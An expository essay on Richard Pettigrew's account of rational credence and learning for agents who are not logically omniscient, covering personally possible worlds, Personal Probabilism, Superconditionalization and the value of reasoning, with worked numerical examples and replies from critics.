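# Pettigrew on credences and learning for agents who are not logically omniscient

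## Why the standard arguments demand certainty of every logical truth, and Hacking's answer

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how confident a rational person should be in the things she considers, and how that confidence should change as she learns. Its basic concept is the credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. A forecaster who is 70% confident of rain has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Philosophers disagree about what credences are about (sentences, thoughts, sets of possible worlds) and use "credal object" as a neutral term. Here the credal objects are sentences.

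The theory's central norm is Probabilism, which requires credences to obey the probability axioms. A logical truth must have credence 1 and a logical falsehood credence 0, and the credence in "A or B" must equal the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in "A and B". So nobody should be more confident of a sentence than of any of its logical consequences, or have different credences in logically equivalent sentences. A person who met these requirements would be logically omniscient. She would be certain of every logical truth, however long, and her credences would respect every logical relation. No human is logically omniscient, and it seems harsh to call everyone irrational for that.

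In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Richard Pettigrew (2020) develops a version of the theory that does not require certainty of every logical truth. He keeps the usual arguments for Bayesian norms but changes the set of worlds they use.

Assuming omniscience is harmless for many purposes. Someone using twenty tosses to judge a coin's bias can survey all the hypotheses and possible results, and can easily see that two heads in a row require a head on the first toss. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1967) described a case where the assumption does harm. A person has to risk money on whether a remote digit of pi is, say, a 7. If she hasn't calculated the digit, a credence of about 0.1 looks sensible. But the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so if she is certain of the axioms, Probabilism requires her credence to be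 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. To comply, she would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

### A Dutch book and a measure of inaccuracy

Bayesians put up with the demand for certainty in every logical truth because two well-known arguments lead to it. Suppose a student who has just learned the truth-table method meets Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". Call this formula T. It is true on all four rows of its truth table, so it is a tautology, but it doesn't look like one. Before she starts on the table, her credence in T is 0.7. Pettigrew takes it as obvious that a student in this position is not irrational, but both standard arguments imply that she is.

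The Dutch Book Argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, ties credences to betting prices. A $1 bet on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in the sentence should be willing to buy the bet for anything less than $0.70 and to sell it for anything more. So the student should be willing to sell a $1 bet on T for $0.71. But T is true at every logically possible world, so whichever one is actual, she receives $0.71, pays out $1 and loses $0.29. She would have lost nothing by refusing to sell.

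A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's credences, that together lose money at every world considered. The student's Dutch book contains only one bet, but some violations of Probabilism require several. A person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain would pay $0.59 for a $1 bet on each, spending $1.18 to collect $1 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that, when the worlds considered are the logically possible ones, there is a Dutch book against a set of credences if and only if it violates Probabilism. Philosophers have long disputed whether a readiness to lose money shows anything wrong with a person's beliefs. Pettigrew does not endorse the argument, but discusses it because it is one of the main arguments for requiring logical omniscience.

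James Joyce's 1998 Accuracy Dominance Argument appeals to accuracy rather than money. It uses an inaccuracy measure, which penalizes a credence for its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Squared error is a common choice. Since T is true at every logically possible world, the student's credence of 0.7 has an inaccuracy of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 at every one of them, while a credence of 1 has an inaccuracy of 0. Her credence is accuracy dominated, meaning that another credence is closer to the truth at every world considered. According to the argument, she can know this without knowing which world is actual, so she has no excuse for staying at 0.7.

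Pettigrew requires the penalty to be strictly proper, which means that a person who calculates expected penalties using her own credence always finds that credence, and no other, to be the best one to have. Squared error meets this requirement. For someone with credence 0.7 in rain, keeping 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while moving to 0.8 has 0.22 and moving to 1 has 0.30. If the penalty were plain distance from the truth, keeping 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and moving to 1 only 0.30, so anyone who thought rain more likely than not would have reason to become certain of it without new evidence. The penalty for a whole set of credences is the sum of the penalties for each. According to the theorem behind the argument, if a measure of this kind is continuous, the credences that are dominated over the logically possible worlds are exactly those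 that violate Probabilism.

### A world where the tautology is false

Both arguments depend on the phrase "at every world considered". So far these have been the logically possible worlds. We can now add a world at which T is false.

| | World where T is true | World where T is false |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the $1 bet on T for $0.71 | loses $0.29 | gains $0.71 |
| Inaccuracy of credence 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
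| Inaccuracy of credence 1 | 0 | 1 |

The student no longer faces a sure loss, because at the new world, where T is false, the student keeps the $0.71 and pays out nothing. A credence of 1 also no longer dominates 0.7, since it does better where T is true but much worse where T is false. No other credence dominates 0.7 either, because every higher credence does worse at the new world and every lower one does worse at the old one.

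Pettigrew stays neutral on what a world with a false tautology could be. Some philosophers take impossible worlds to be concrete places, and others build them out of facts or sentences. He needs only that each world makes each credal object either true or false. For the arithmetic above, a world can be a list of sentences with "true" or "false" beside each, and T can be marked "false".

In his 1967 article *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, Ian Hacking recognized that the Dutch Book Argument depends on which worlds one counts. The argument establishes Probabilism only if one counts no worlds beyond the logically possible ones, and one must count all of those to avoid ruling out credences that obey Probabilism. If one left out the worlds where it stays dry, for example, someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would lose money at every remaining world by selling a bet on rain for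 $0.71, so that ordinary credence would count as irrational. Bayesians had therefore counted all and only the logically possible worlds, but that choice was a premise, and one can ask for a reason to accept it.

Daniel Garber developed Hacking's idea in 1983 and used it to explain how a scientist can become more confident in a theory by discovering that it entails some long-known fact. Robbie Williams, in *Rational Illogicality* (2018), applied it to the accuracy argument for people who are unsure which logic is correct. Pettigrew's agents, by contrast, are sure that classical logic is correct and unsure only about what follows from what in it.

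### Which worlds should count

The dominance-relevant worlds are the ones we consider when we ask whether one option is better than another "at every world." Pettigrew looks for the smallest set of worlds that makes dominance reasoning sound, meaning that a person is irrational if she takes one option when another is better at every world in the set. The smaller the set, the easier it is for one option to beat another throughout it, and the more people count as irrational.

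If only the actual world counted in judging rationality, anyone who bet on heads and saw tails would have been irrational. That confuses the rational choice with the one that happened to be best. Counting all the metaphysically possible worlds, those that could really have obtained given what things are, is still too strict. For example, the civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Since they are the same man, there is no metaphysically possible world at which Carmichael was a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and Ture was not. Someone who has never heard of the name change has no way to see this, and it would be unfair to call her irrational for making a bet that goes well only at such a world.

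Pettigrew rejects the next candidate, the logically possible worlds, for the same reason. A person may not have reasoned long enough to exclude a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. These verdicts all rest on what he calls a very rough account of rationality, on which a rational person does as well as her limited time and abilities allow, judged by what she herself is in a position to see. Her mistake does not count against her rationality if only someone better informed could see that another option was certain to be better.

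An agent's personally possible worlds, in Hacking's phrase, are the worlds she has not yet ruled out. She can rule worlds out by looking, hearing testimony, proving things, analysing concepts, or using any other mental process that excludes them. Seeing a goat in front of her rules out the worlds without a goat there, and finishing the truth table for Peirce's Law rules out the worlds where the formula is false. If an option is worse at every remaining world, she can see from her own perspective that it is worse, and she has no excuse for taking it. Her options should therefore be judged at exactly these worlds, because leaving some out would condemn her for what she cannot see, and adding others would let her defend a bad choice by pointing to worlds she has already excluded.

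Pettigrew avoids defining these worlds as the ones compatible with what a person believes or knows, though Hacking eventually settled on the definition in terms of knowledge. Both definitions require all-or-nothing states of belief or knowledge in addition to credences, and some Bayesians doubt that such states exist. Without them, Pettigrew has no firm definition of "ruled out". He suggests that a world is ruled out when it has been excluded by a process that tends not to exclude the actual world, but he does not commit himself to this. Like most Bayesians, he takes the arrival of new information as given and asks what credences should follow.

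### The case for omniscience as an ideal

The step from Carmichael to the primes is the most open to challenge. Pettigrew treats the two shortfalls alike, although the person lacks evidence in the first case and only reasoning in the second. Declan Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that they are different in kind. He defends what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis, that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters.

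The argument starts with a demon like the one Descartes imagined. If the demon feeds someone false sensory experiences, she ends up wrong about nearly everything around her but may still be perfectly rational. If it instead makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them for that reason, we are inclined to say that it has damaged her rationality. David Christensen gives a more everyday example. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs mean danger, but has no idea that Kelly is near one. Neither realizes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly seems to be at fault. According to Smithies, the difference is in where justification comes from. Empirical beliefs are justified by experience, which can mislead. Logical truths, he thinks, are themselves the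 justification for believing them, so everyone already has conclusive reason to be certain of each one, whether or not they have noticed it.

These examples involve gross errors or very short inferences, so they show only that some logical failures are irrational. Pettigrew can accept this, and he can criticize Kelly because the inference would have taken her almost no effort. The case for full omniscience relies on a further claim of Christensen's, that respecting logical relations is part of good thinking and that someone who removed every lapse of this kind would end up omniscient. Smithies grants that no human being could do this. He replies that, in Christensen's words, "we need not grade on effort", since ideals in chess or morality may also be beyond our reach and we can still use them to rank what we do.

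Smithies also recognizes an ordinary standard, which takes human limits into account. By this standard, someone who has checked a fairly complex proof several times should still refuse to bet her house against a nickel that it is correct, although by the ideal standard she should take the bet. The ordinary standard also says that a person who faces fifty theorems and fifty negations of theorems, and can do no better than chance at telling them apart, should have a credence of 0.5 in each. Smithies and Pettigrew therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Smithies agrees that the logic student is reasonable by the standard we apply to one another, and Pettigrew accepts omniscience for agents for whom reasoning takes no time or effort. They disagree about whether the student nevertheless falls short of being fully rational, through no fault of her own. Many Bayesians would say that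 she does. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) describes restricting omniscience to the ideally rational person as a very popular view.

Logical omniscience has opponents even as an ideal. Mattias Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that the demand for omniscience can conflict with the demand to follow the evidence. A reasoner who never makes a logical mistake might still receive strong evidence that her logical beliefs are irrational. Skipper argues that it would be dogmatic for her to stay certain despite this evidence, even though she is infallible.

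The bet of a house against a nickel is also awkward for Pettigrew. If checking the proof has ruled out every world where the theorem is false, those worlds no longer count, and any credence below 1 is again dominated. To defend refusing the bet as rational, he would have to say that several careful checks had not yet ruled those worlds out.

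## Credences before and after learning that one sentence is a disjunction

Pettigrew's main example follows a person's credences as she rules worlds out. She has credences in only three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but she has not yet looked at how the sentences are built and sees no logical connection between them. All eight combinations of truth and falsehood are therefore personally possible worlds for her. The table names each world by the truth values of A, B and C, in that order. At TFF, for example, A is true while B and C are false, which is logically impossible because "A or B" is true whenever A is.

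| World | After she learns that C is "A or B" | After she also learns that A and B are incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | possible | ruled out |
| TTF | ruled out | ruled out |
| TFT | possible | possible |
| TFF | ruled out | ruled out |
| FTT | possible | possible |
| FTF | ruled out | ruled out |
| FFT | ruled out | ruled out |
| FFF | possible | possible |

Pettigrew replaces Probabilism with a norm he calls Personal Probabilism, which requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth-value assignments of her personally possible worlds. Each world has a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. Her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

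Suppose her credences are 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C. Standard Probabilism forbids this, because C follows from A and she is more confident of A than of C. But weights of 0.2 on TTT, 0.1 on TTF, 0.3 on TFF and 0.4 on FFF produce exactly these credences, so Personal Probabilism allows them. At this stage it allows any three credences at all. One way to find suitable weights is to draw a number at random between 0 and 1 and count a sentence as true if its credence is higher than that number. Each world's weight is the chance that this method produces it.

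### From averages to constraints

Both dominance arguments lead to Personal Probabilism if the worlds considered are the personally possible ones. For any set of worlds, the credences that avoid a Dutch book are exactly the weighted averages of the worlds in the set, and so are the credences that avoid accuracy dominance. De Finetti proved the Dutch book result, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the accuracy result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. The 2007 proof uses only the list of truth-value patterns that the worlds produce, so Pettigrew can add logically impossible patterns to the list and the theorem still holds.

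It helps to picture three credences as a point in a cube, with the eight worlds at its corners. The averages of all eight corners fill the cube. When the person learns that C is "A or B", she rules out TTF, TFF, FTF and FFT, and the averages of the four remaining corners fill a tetrahedron with a sixth of the cube's volume. Writing c(A) for her credence in A, the points in it are those where

c(A) ≤ c(C), c(B) ≤ c(C) and c(C) ≤ c(A) + c(B).

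The inequalities follow from the four possible worlds. C is true at every world where A or B is true, so it gets at least as much weight as either of them. It is true only at those worlds, so it gets at most the sum of their weights. Conversely, any credences that satisfy the inequalities come from exactly one set of weights: c(A) + c(B) − c(C) on TTT, c(C) − c(B) on TFT, c(C) − c(A) on FTT, and 1 − c(C) on FFF.

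Her old credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 now break the norm. She would pay $0.59 for a $1 bet on A and sell a $1 bet on C for $0.21, which leaves her $0.38 down. At all four remaining worlds C is true if A is, so whenever she wins the first bet she must pay out on the second, and she loses at least $0.38. Before she learned that C is a disjunction, TFF was still possible, and she would have made $0.62 there. Her credences now also fail the accuracy argument. By squared error, credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 beat hers by 0.48 at FTT and by 0.08 at each of the other three worlds, though they would have done worse at TFF.

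If she then learns that A and B are incompatible, she also rules out TTT. At each of the three remaining worlds, C is true exactly when one of A and B is, so her credences must satisfy c(C) = c(A) + c(B), which is the usual addition rule for exclusive alternatives. Hacking had already noticed that a person picks up the standard axioms piecemeal, as she learns the logical facts each one depends on.

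### Is the norm empty?

A norm that allows everything at the outset, and tightens only as worlds are ruled out, may never constrain anyone. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci raises this worry about Williams's version, where the worlds that count are those that might be actual as far as the person is concerned. He imagines a logic student who has understood a proof of the completeness theorem and accepts all its premises, but still isn't certain of the conclusion. She can always say that, as far as she is concerned, the conclusion might be false. He also considers someone who has a credence of one half in rain, one half in snow, and three quarters in "rain or snow". These credences would violate the addition rule if she thought rain and snow excluded each other, but we can always describe her as thinking that it might do both. Dogramaci admits that he has no argument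 for always preferring the more charitable description, but he finds it plausible that we should.

Pettigrew replies that the worry rests on a quantifier shift. Even if there is no sentence that everyone must be certain of, it doesn't follow that nobody must be certain of anything. Pettigrew has taught logic many times and has repeatedly proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". He has ruled out every world where this fails, so he must be certain of it, even if a beginner need not be. He could still break the norm, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes. Ruling out worlds normally makes him certain of whatever is true at all the remaining worlds, but if that link failed and left him with a credence of 0.5, he would be irrational by his own standard.

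The second half of this reply matters more than the first, because Dogramaci's examples concern a single student who has understood a proof and don't switch from one person to another. Dogramaci denies that we can show this student to be at fault. Pettigrew can show it only if there is a fact about which worlds she has ruled out that doesn't depend on her credences or on what she says might be so. Dogramaci himself suggests that a defender of the approach would need such independent constraints. Pettigrew tentatively suggests that reliable processes rule worlds out, which would supply one.

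### Einstein, Mercury and two ways of learning

The person in the example learned what C says without having had a credence in the sentence "C is the disjunction of A and B". Learning this only eliminated some of the worlds she had considered possible. In the usual Bayesian description of learning, a person becomes certain of a sentence E that she already had a credence in. She then conditionalizes, which means that her new credence in any sentence X is her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E. Pettigrew argues that logical learning takes both forms, and he shows why with a case that the philosopher Clark Glymour had used against Bayesians.

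In 1915 Einstein argued for his new gravitational field equations by showing that they explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts in a way that Newton's theory had not accounted for. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century, so Einstein was presumably already certain of it. But conditionalizing on something that already has credence 1 changes nothing, so it seems that old evidence can never support a new theory. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, attributes this problem to the assumption of logical omniscience. If Einstein had been logically omniscient, he would have seen at once what his equations entailed, and his initial confidence in them would have reflected it. Instead, he had to discover that the hypothesis H entails the evidence E, and on Garber's account this discovery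 raised his confidence.

If we model the discovery only by ruling out worlds, with credences in H and E only, the obvious world to remove is the one where H is true and E is false. Removing it doesn't change Einstein's credence in H, because he was already certain of E and so gave that world zero credence. It would also understate what he learned, since the claim that H entails E is stronger than the claim that H isn't true while E is false.

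Garber therefore gives "H entails E" a credence of its own. In his numerical example, E has credence 1, and the weights are as follows.

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in H starts at 0.4. When the scientist learns that H entails E, she keeps only the left-hand column, and her credence in H rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proves that for any starting credences in H and in the entailment strictly between 0 and 1, there are weights that make learning the entailment raise the credence in H. Other weights make it fall. For example, with 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, both starting credences are still 0.4, but learning the entailment lowers the credence in H to 0.25.

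According to Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, discovering that a theory H entails the evidence supports H if and only if the scientist thought the entailment more likely supposing H true than supposing it false. In Garber's table, these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. Jeffrey also gives a case where discovering an entailment counts against a theory. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, we should trust it less, since it probably implies everything and is inconsistent.

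Garber leaves it to historians to establish whether Einstein's credences met this condition. Philosophers have since tried to extend the approach to theories that explain the evidence without entailing it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

Conditionalizing can't model all of this learning either. Take someone with credences in H, E and "H entails E" who doesn't yet grasp what the third sentence means. To grasp it, she has to rule out only the world where H is true, E is false and "H entails E" is true. She can't do this by becoming certain of one of her three sentences, because none of them is false at that world alone. Adding a fourth sentence that denies exactly this combination doesn't help, because she would then have sixteen worlds, including some where the new sentence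 has the wrong truth value, and would first have to learn what that sentence means. Garber avoids the problem by requiring his scientist to respect the link between entailment and truth from the start. Pettigrew wants to describe how an agent could come to respect it, so he needs to let the agent rule out worlds directly.

### Updating when there is no sentence to condition on

Such a rule is also needed outside logic. Jeffrey describes someone about to hear a recording of Shakespeare who is sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud but has no idea which. After a few words, she is about 90% confident that it is Gielgud. Something about the voice justifies the change, but she can't put it into a sentence, let alone one she already had a credence in.

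Pettigrew's rule for all these cases is Superconditionalization. It applies to a person's plan for responding to whatever she might learn. Divide her set W of personally possible worlds into sets E₁, …, Eₖ that don't overlap and together cover W, where each set is something she might learn. Call her prior credences c, and let cᵢ be the credences she plans to adopt on learning Eᵢ. The norm requires that there be weights λ(w), none negative and adding up to 1, such that for every sentence X she has a credence in:

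- c(X) is the sum of λ(w) over the worlds in W where X is true.
- cᵢ(X) is the sum of λ(w) over the worlds in Eᵢ where X is true, divided by the sum of λ(w) over all the worlds in Eᵢ, whenever that divisor is above zero.

The same weights on the worlds must yield the person's credences both before and after she learns. In effect, she must update as if she had started with credences in the worlds themselves and conditionalized on the set of worlds compatible with what she learned.

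The person who knows that C is "A or B" has four worlds left. Pettigrew gives her credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. She is about to complete a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. The formulas given earlier fix the weights at 2/12 on TTT, 1/12 on TFT, 6/12 on FTT and 3/12 on FFF. If the table shows that both are true, all three of her credences go to 1. If it shows that they aren't, she drops TTT and divides the other weights by the remaining 10/12, which gives 1/10 on TFT, 6/10 on FTT and 3/10 on FFF. Her new credences are therefore 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C.

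If she planned to keep her credence in A at 1/4 after learning that A and B aren't both true, a bookmaker could guarantee her a loss by trading bets with her at prices set by her credences. First he buys a $1 bet on A from her for $0.25. He also sells her $0.60 bets on A and on B, and buys a $0.60 bet on C from her. Those three bets cost her a net $0.10, and together they pay her $0.60 if A and B are both true and nothing otherwise. If both are true, she ends up losing $0.25. If not, he sells the $1 bet on A back to her for $0.25, which cancels the first sale and leaves her with a loss of $0.10.

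Pettigrew proves that such a strategy exists against a plan exactly when the plan breaks Superconditionalization. He also proves that a plan breaks it exactly when some alternative prior and plan have a lower total inaccuracy at every world. In both proofs, he writes the prior and all the planned credences as one list of numbers. For each world, he makes another list by replacing both the prior and the credences she would adopt there with the truth values at that world. The plan obeys the norm exactly when its list is a weighted average of the lists for the worlds. If it isn't, a flat surface (a hyperplane) separates it from all of them, and the surface's coefficients give the stakes for a losing set of bets. For the accuracy proof, he instead takes the weighted average nearest to the plan's list and uses a result of Predd and colleagues to find a prior and plan that are less inaccurate at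 every world. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, reach the same norm without assuming that what a person learns is true.

### How much the norm leaves open

The truth-table example makes Superconditionalization look more informative than it is. With four worlds, there are four unknown weights and four equations to fix them, one for each of the person's three credences and one requiring the weights to add up to 1. Before she learned what C says, there were eight worlds, and so eight unknown weights, but still only four equations.

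Suppose her credence in each of A, B and C is 1/2 at that earlier stage, and she is about to find out whether C is "A or B". All three rows of this table fit her prior credences.

| Weights before learning | Credences in A, B and C after learning that C is "A or B" |
|---|---|
| 1/2 on TTT, 1/2 on FFF | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1/8 on every world | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 1/2 on TFT, 1/2 on FTF | 1, 0, 1 |

The middle row is probably what most people would expect, since she treats the three sentences as unrelated until she learns otherwise. In the top row, she learns something new about C, but her credences stay the same. In the bottom row, she becomes certain that A is true and B is false just from learning that C is their disjunction. Superconditionalization permits this, although it seems absurd.

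Her new credence in C can be anything from 1/2 to 1, and her new credence in A can be anything from 0 to 1. At the four worlds she rules out, A and C are never true together, so their average truth values there add up to at most 1. Her prior credences in A and C add up to exactly 1, so her new credences in them must add up to at least 1. C is true at every remaining world where A is true, so her new credence in C must be at least 1/2.

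Giving her credences in more sentences doesn't supply enough equations if she hasn't grasped how those sentences are related either, since n such sentences give her 2ⁿ worlds and only n + 1 equations. Garber had rejected a rival model of logical learning partly because it also left the new credences undetermined. In that model, a person who learns that H entails E sets her credence in E given H to 1 and then restores coherence however she likes. Garber objected that her credence in H could go up, go down or stay the same. Much the same objection applies to Superconditionalization when worlds drop out directly. Pettigrew could answer that Bayesians have always left people free to choose their priors, but in ordinary conditionalizing the prior credences, once chosen, determine the new ones, and here they don't.

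Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, studies the closely related question of when we can represent a change of credence as conditionalizing on something, even if the person has no sentence for it. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this in 1982 for a change to a single new set of credences. With finitely many worlds, the representation exists if and only if every world that has a positive credence afterwards had one before. Huttegger extends the result to all the credences a person might end up with. In that case, the representation exists if and only if her prior is a weighted average of those possible later credences. Pettigrew's truth-table plan meets this condition, with weights of 1/6 and 5/6 on the two outcomes. For example, the prior credence in A is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4.

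Huttegger's theorem differs slightly from Pettigrew's. It concerns people who have a credence in every world, and the propositions they condition on can be whatever the mathematics requires. Pettigrew fixes in advance which sets of worlds the person might learn, so his norm adds a further condition, that the credences planned for each set of positive weight be a weighted average of the worlds in it. The absurd plan satisfies both conditions. If she would adopt credences of 1, 0 and 1 in A, B and C on learning that C is "A or B", she need only plan to adopt 0, 1 and 0 on learning that it isn't, since with equal weight the two average to 1/2 for each sentence.

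Huttegger accordingly treats such a representation as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning. He describes a person who will end up in one of two states of opinion and, whichever she is in, will be 90% confident that she is in the other. The change meets this condition as long as her prior is an average of the two, even though something has plainly gone wrong with her opinions about herself.

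## When failing to reason, or reasoning wrongly, is irrational

Personal Probabilism and Superconditionalization apply to the worlds that a person hasn't yet ruled out, but neither norm requires her to rule any out. If the student who meets Peirce's Law, the formula T, never starts on its truth table, the worlds where T is false stay possible for her, and she can remain unsure of T for the rest of her life without breaking either norm. Pettigrew seems to have no criticism to make of her laziness, whereas someone who thinks that rationality requires omniscience can at least tell her that each logical truth she learns would make her less irrational.

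### What reasoning is worth

His answer, which Hacking had already suggested, uses a theorem about the value of information. Philosophers usually credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson had proved it in 1931. Suppose someone will make a decision on Wednesday and can get free information on Tuesday. She will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much she values an outcome. According to the theorem, on Monday she never expects to do worse by getting the information. She expects to do strictly better if she gives positive credence to a result that would change her choice.

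Human beings need time and effort to get logical information by reasoning, but the same calculation shows how much that information is worth. A person should do a piece of reasoning if the expected gain outweighs the time and effort it takes, and we can criticize her if she doesn't.

Say someone offers the student a bet that wins her $10 if T is a tautology and loses her $10 if it isn't, and her credence that T is a tautology is 0.6. If she decides at once, she should take the bet, which is worth 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2 to her. If she completes the truth table first, she expects a 60% chance of finding that T is a tautology and winning $10, and a 40% chance of finding that it isn't and declining the bet, so this plan is worth $6. If the effort of completing the table costs her less than the $4 difference, she should complete it before deciding.

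In fact T is a tautology, so she can't lose the bet. She would win $10 by betting without checking the truth table, and $10 minus the cost of her effort by checking it first. But the criticism concerns how the choice looks from her own point of view.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make what you do depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking first is rational only when it achieves this. The student's plan meets their condition, since she would bet only if T came out true on every row.

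The same reasoning takes more effort for some people than for others, so Pettigrew can say that doubting De Morgan's laws is irrational for a logic teacher but perhaps not for a first-year student. He can also explain why we criticize a competent reasoner who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A", since seeing this takes almost no effort. He doesn't need to draw a line between obvious logical truths and subtle ones to do either.

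The theorem also has a version for accuracy, which applies even when no decision depends on T. On this version, a person never expects free information to make her credences less accurate. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, the student expects her credence of 0.6 to have an inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and she expects the truth table to reduce this to 0. Whether the improvement justifies the effort depends on how much she values accuracy. If she would pay $10 to remove one unit of inaccuracy, she should check T whenever doing so costs less than $2.40.

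These calculations are simple because the student's credence in T is the total weight of the worlds where T is true. A person's credences may also fit several sets of weights that give the same reasoning different values. Pettigrew counts an option as mandatory if it is best on every set, which is a hard test to pass. Suppose the person who has a credence of 1/2 in each of A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is "A or B", is offered a bet that wins $10 if C is true and loses $10 if it is false. She can first find out whether C is "A or B".

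| Weights | Value of deciding now | Value of finding out first |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 on TTT, 1/2 on FFF | $0 | $0 |
| 1/8 on every world | $0 | $2.50 |
| 1/2 on TFT, 1/2 on FTF | $0 | $5 |

In the middle row, she has an even chance of learning that C is "A or B". Her credence in C would then rise to 3/4 and make the bet worth $5. Otherwise it would fall to 1/4 and she would decline. In the top row, finding out would leave all her credences unchanged, so she would gain neither money nor accuracy. If finding out has any downside, it isn't best on every set of weights, and she isn't obliged to do it. By this test, someone who won't take a second to read C properly does nothing wrong, although this is the kind of laziness that Pettigrew wanted to criticize.

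### When reasoning costs nothing

Pettigrew also uses the theorem to explain why logical omniscience seems like an ideal. For an agent with no limits on computation, processing or storage, logical reasoning uses no scarce resources, and he concludes that rationality requires such an agent to be logically omniscient. It doesn't require her to know every empirical fact, because gathering evidence would still use some. So he accepts Smithies's Asymmetry Thesis, but only for such agents and for a different reason.

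This conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose the student has become certain, without checking, that T is not a tautology. She would decline the bet now, which is worth $0. She is sure that a truth table would confirm her opinion and that she would still decline, so she expects checking first to be worth $0 too. She expects no gain in accuracy either, because she thinks her credence of 0 is already perfectly accurate. If checking costs anything, she expects it to be a waste, and if it is free, she is indifferent between checking and not checking. Yet she is passing up a bet that would certainly win her $10.

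Personal Probabilism permits a dogmatic agent's certainty, since it lets her give zero weight to worlds she hasn't ruled out. She can therefore stay wrong about logic indefinitely, even with unlimited powers of reasoning, and the theorem gives us no grounds to criticize her.

One could add a norm that requires some positive weight on every world not yet ruled out. This would give the student a reason to check if checking were free, but it would do little for human beings. With a credence of 0.01 in T, she would have a 1% chance of winning $10 by checking, so she should check only if it cost her less than 10 cents. She would have even less reason to check if she were more confident in her mistake.

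### Ruling out worlds without noticing

Another objection is that Hacking's approach only postpones the original problem. Requiring certainty in logical truths seemed harsh because a person may not notice that a sentence is true at every logically possible world. Perhaps she can also fail to notice that a sentence is true at every personally possible world. Pettigrew calls this the threat of revenge. He replies that the cases differ because a sentence is true at all her personally possible worlds only if her own thinking or experience has ruled out every world where it is false, and he says this cannot happen without her realizing it.

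That is plausible for a single piece of reasoning, such as a completed truth table, but less so for several pieces taken together. Suppose a mathematician proves in March that A implies B and in May that B implies C, but never puts the two results together. At any world where A is true and C is false, one of the two implications fails, whether B is true or not. Together, her proofs have therefore ruled out all such worlds, though she may not have realized this, and Personal Probabilism forbids her to be more confident of A than of C.

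Skipper and Bjerring prove a related result in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. If we try to guarantee a minimum of logical competence by excluding every world that violates a trivial inference, we bring back full omniscience. Any long proof consists of trivial steps, so a world where its premises are true and its conclusion false must violate at least one of them. But if we exclude none of these worlds, as Hacking's view allows, a person can count as rational however little she infers. Ellery Eells had complained that she need only be unaware of any incoherence.

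Skipper and Bjerring avoid both results by modelling what a person can infer within a fixed number of steps, n, using a fixed set of inference rules. Suppose B follows from A within n steps and her credence in A is 0.7. Her credence in B may be lower for now, but some reasoning of at most n steps would raise it to at least 0.7. The model avoids omniscience because she can't always combine these inferences and stay within n steps. If n is 1, she may be able to infer B from A, or C from B, but not C from A.

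Skipper and Bjerring complain that Hacking leaves out what ordinary people can and cannot infer. Pettigrew partly agrees. His own norms cover when to put effort into reasoning and how to update afterwards, but not how reasoning leads someone to rule out a world. He regards that as part of what Jonathan Weisberg calls the input problem, and suggests that he could adopt Skipper and Bjerring's answer to it. However, Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should prescribe which inferences to make, since someone who made every inference within her reach would fill her mind with trivia. Pettigrew's test does prescribe inferences, but few trivial ones, because they would rarely be worth the effort.

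### Bob's miscalculation

Staffel and De Bona describe someone who does reason but gets the wrong answer. Bob wants to hang a swing from a tree for his children, so he calculates whether the tree can withstand the force. The calculation is well within his abilities, but he makes an error and concludes that the swing is safe when it isn't. If his calculation counts as ruling out the worlds where the swing is unsafe, he has ruled out the actual world, and Superconditionalization requires him to update accordingly. He is certain, so like the dogmatic student, he expects no gain from checking his work.

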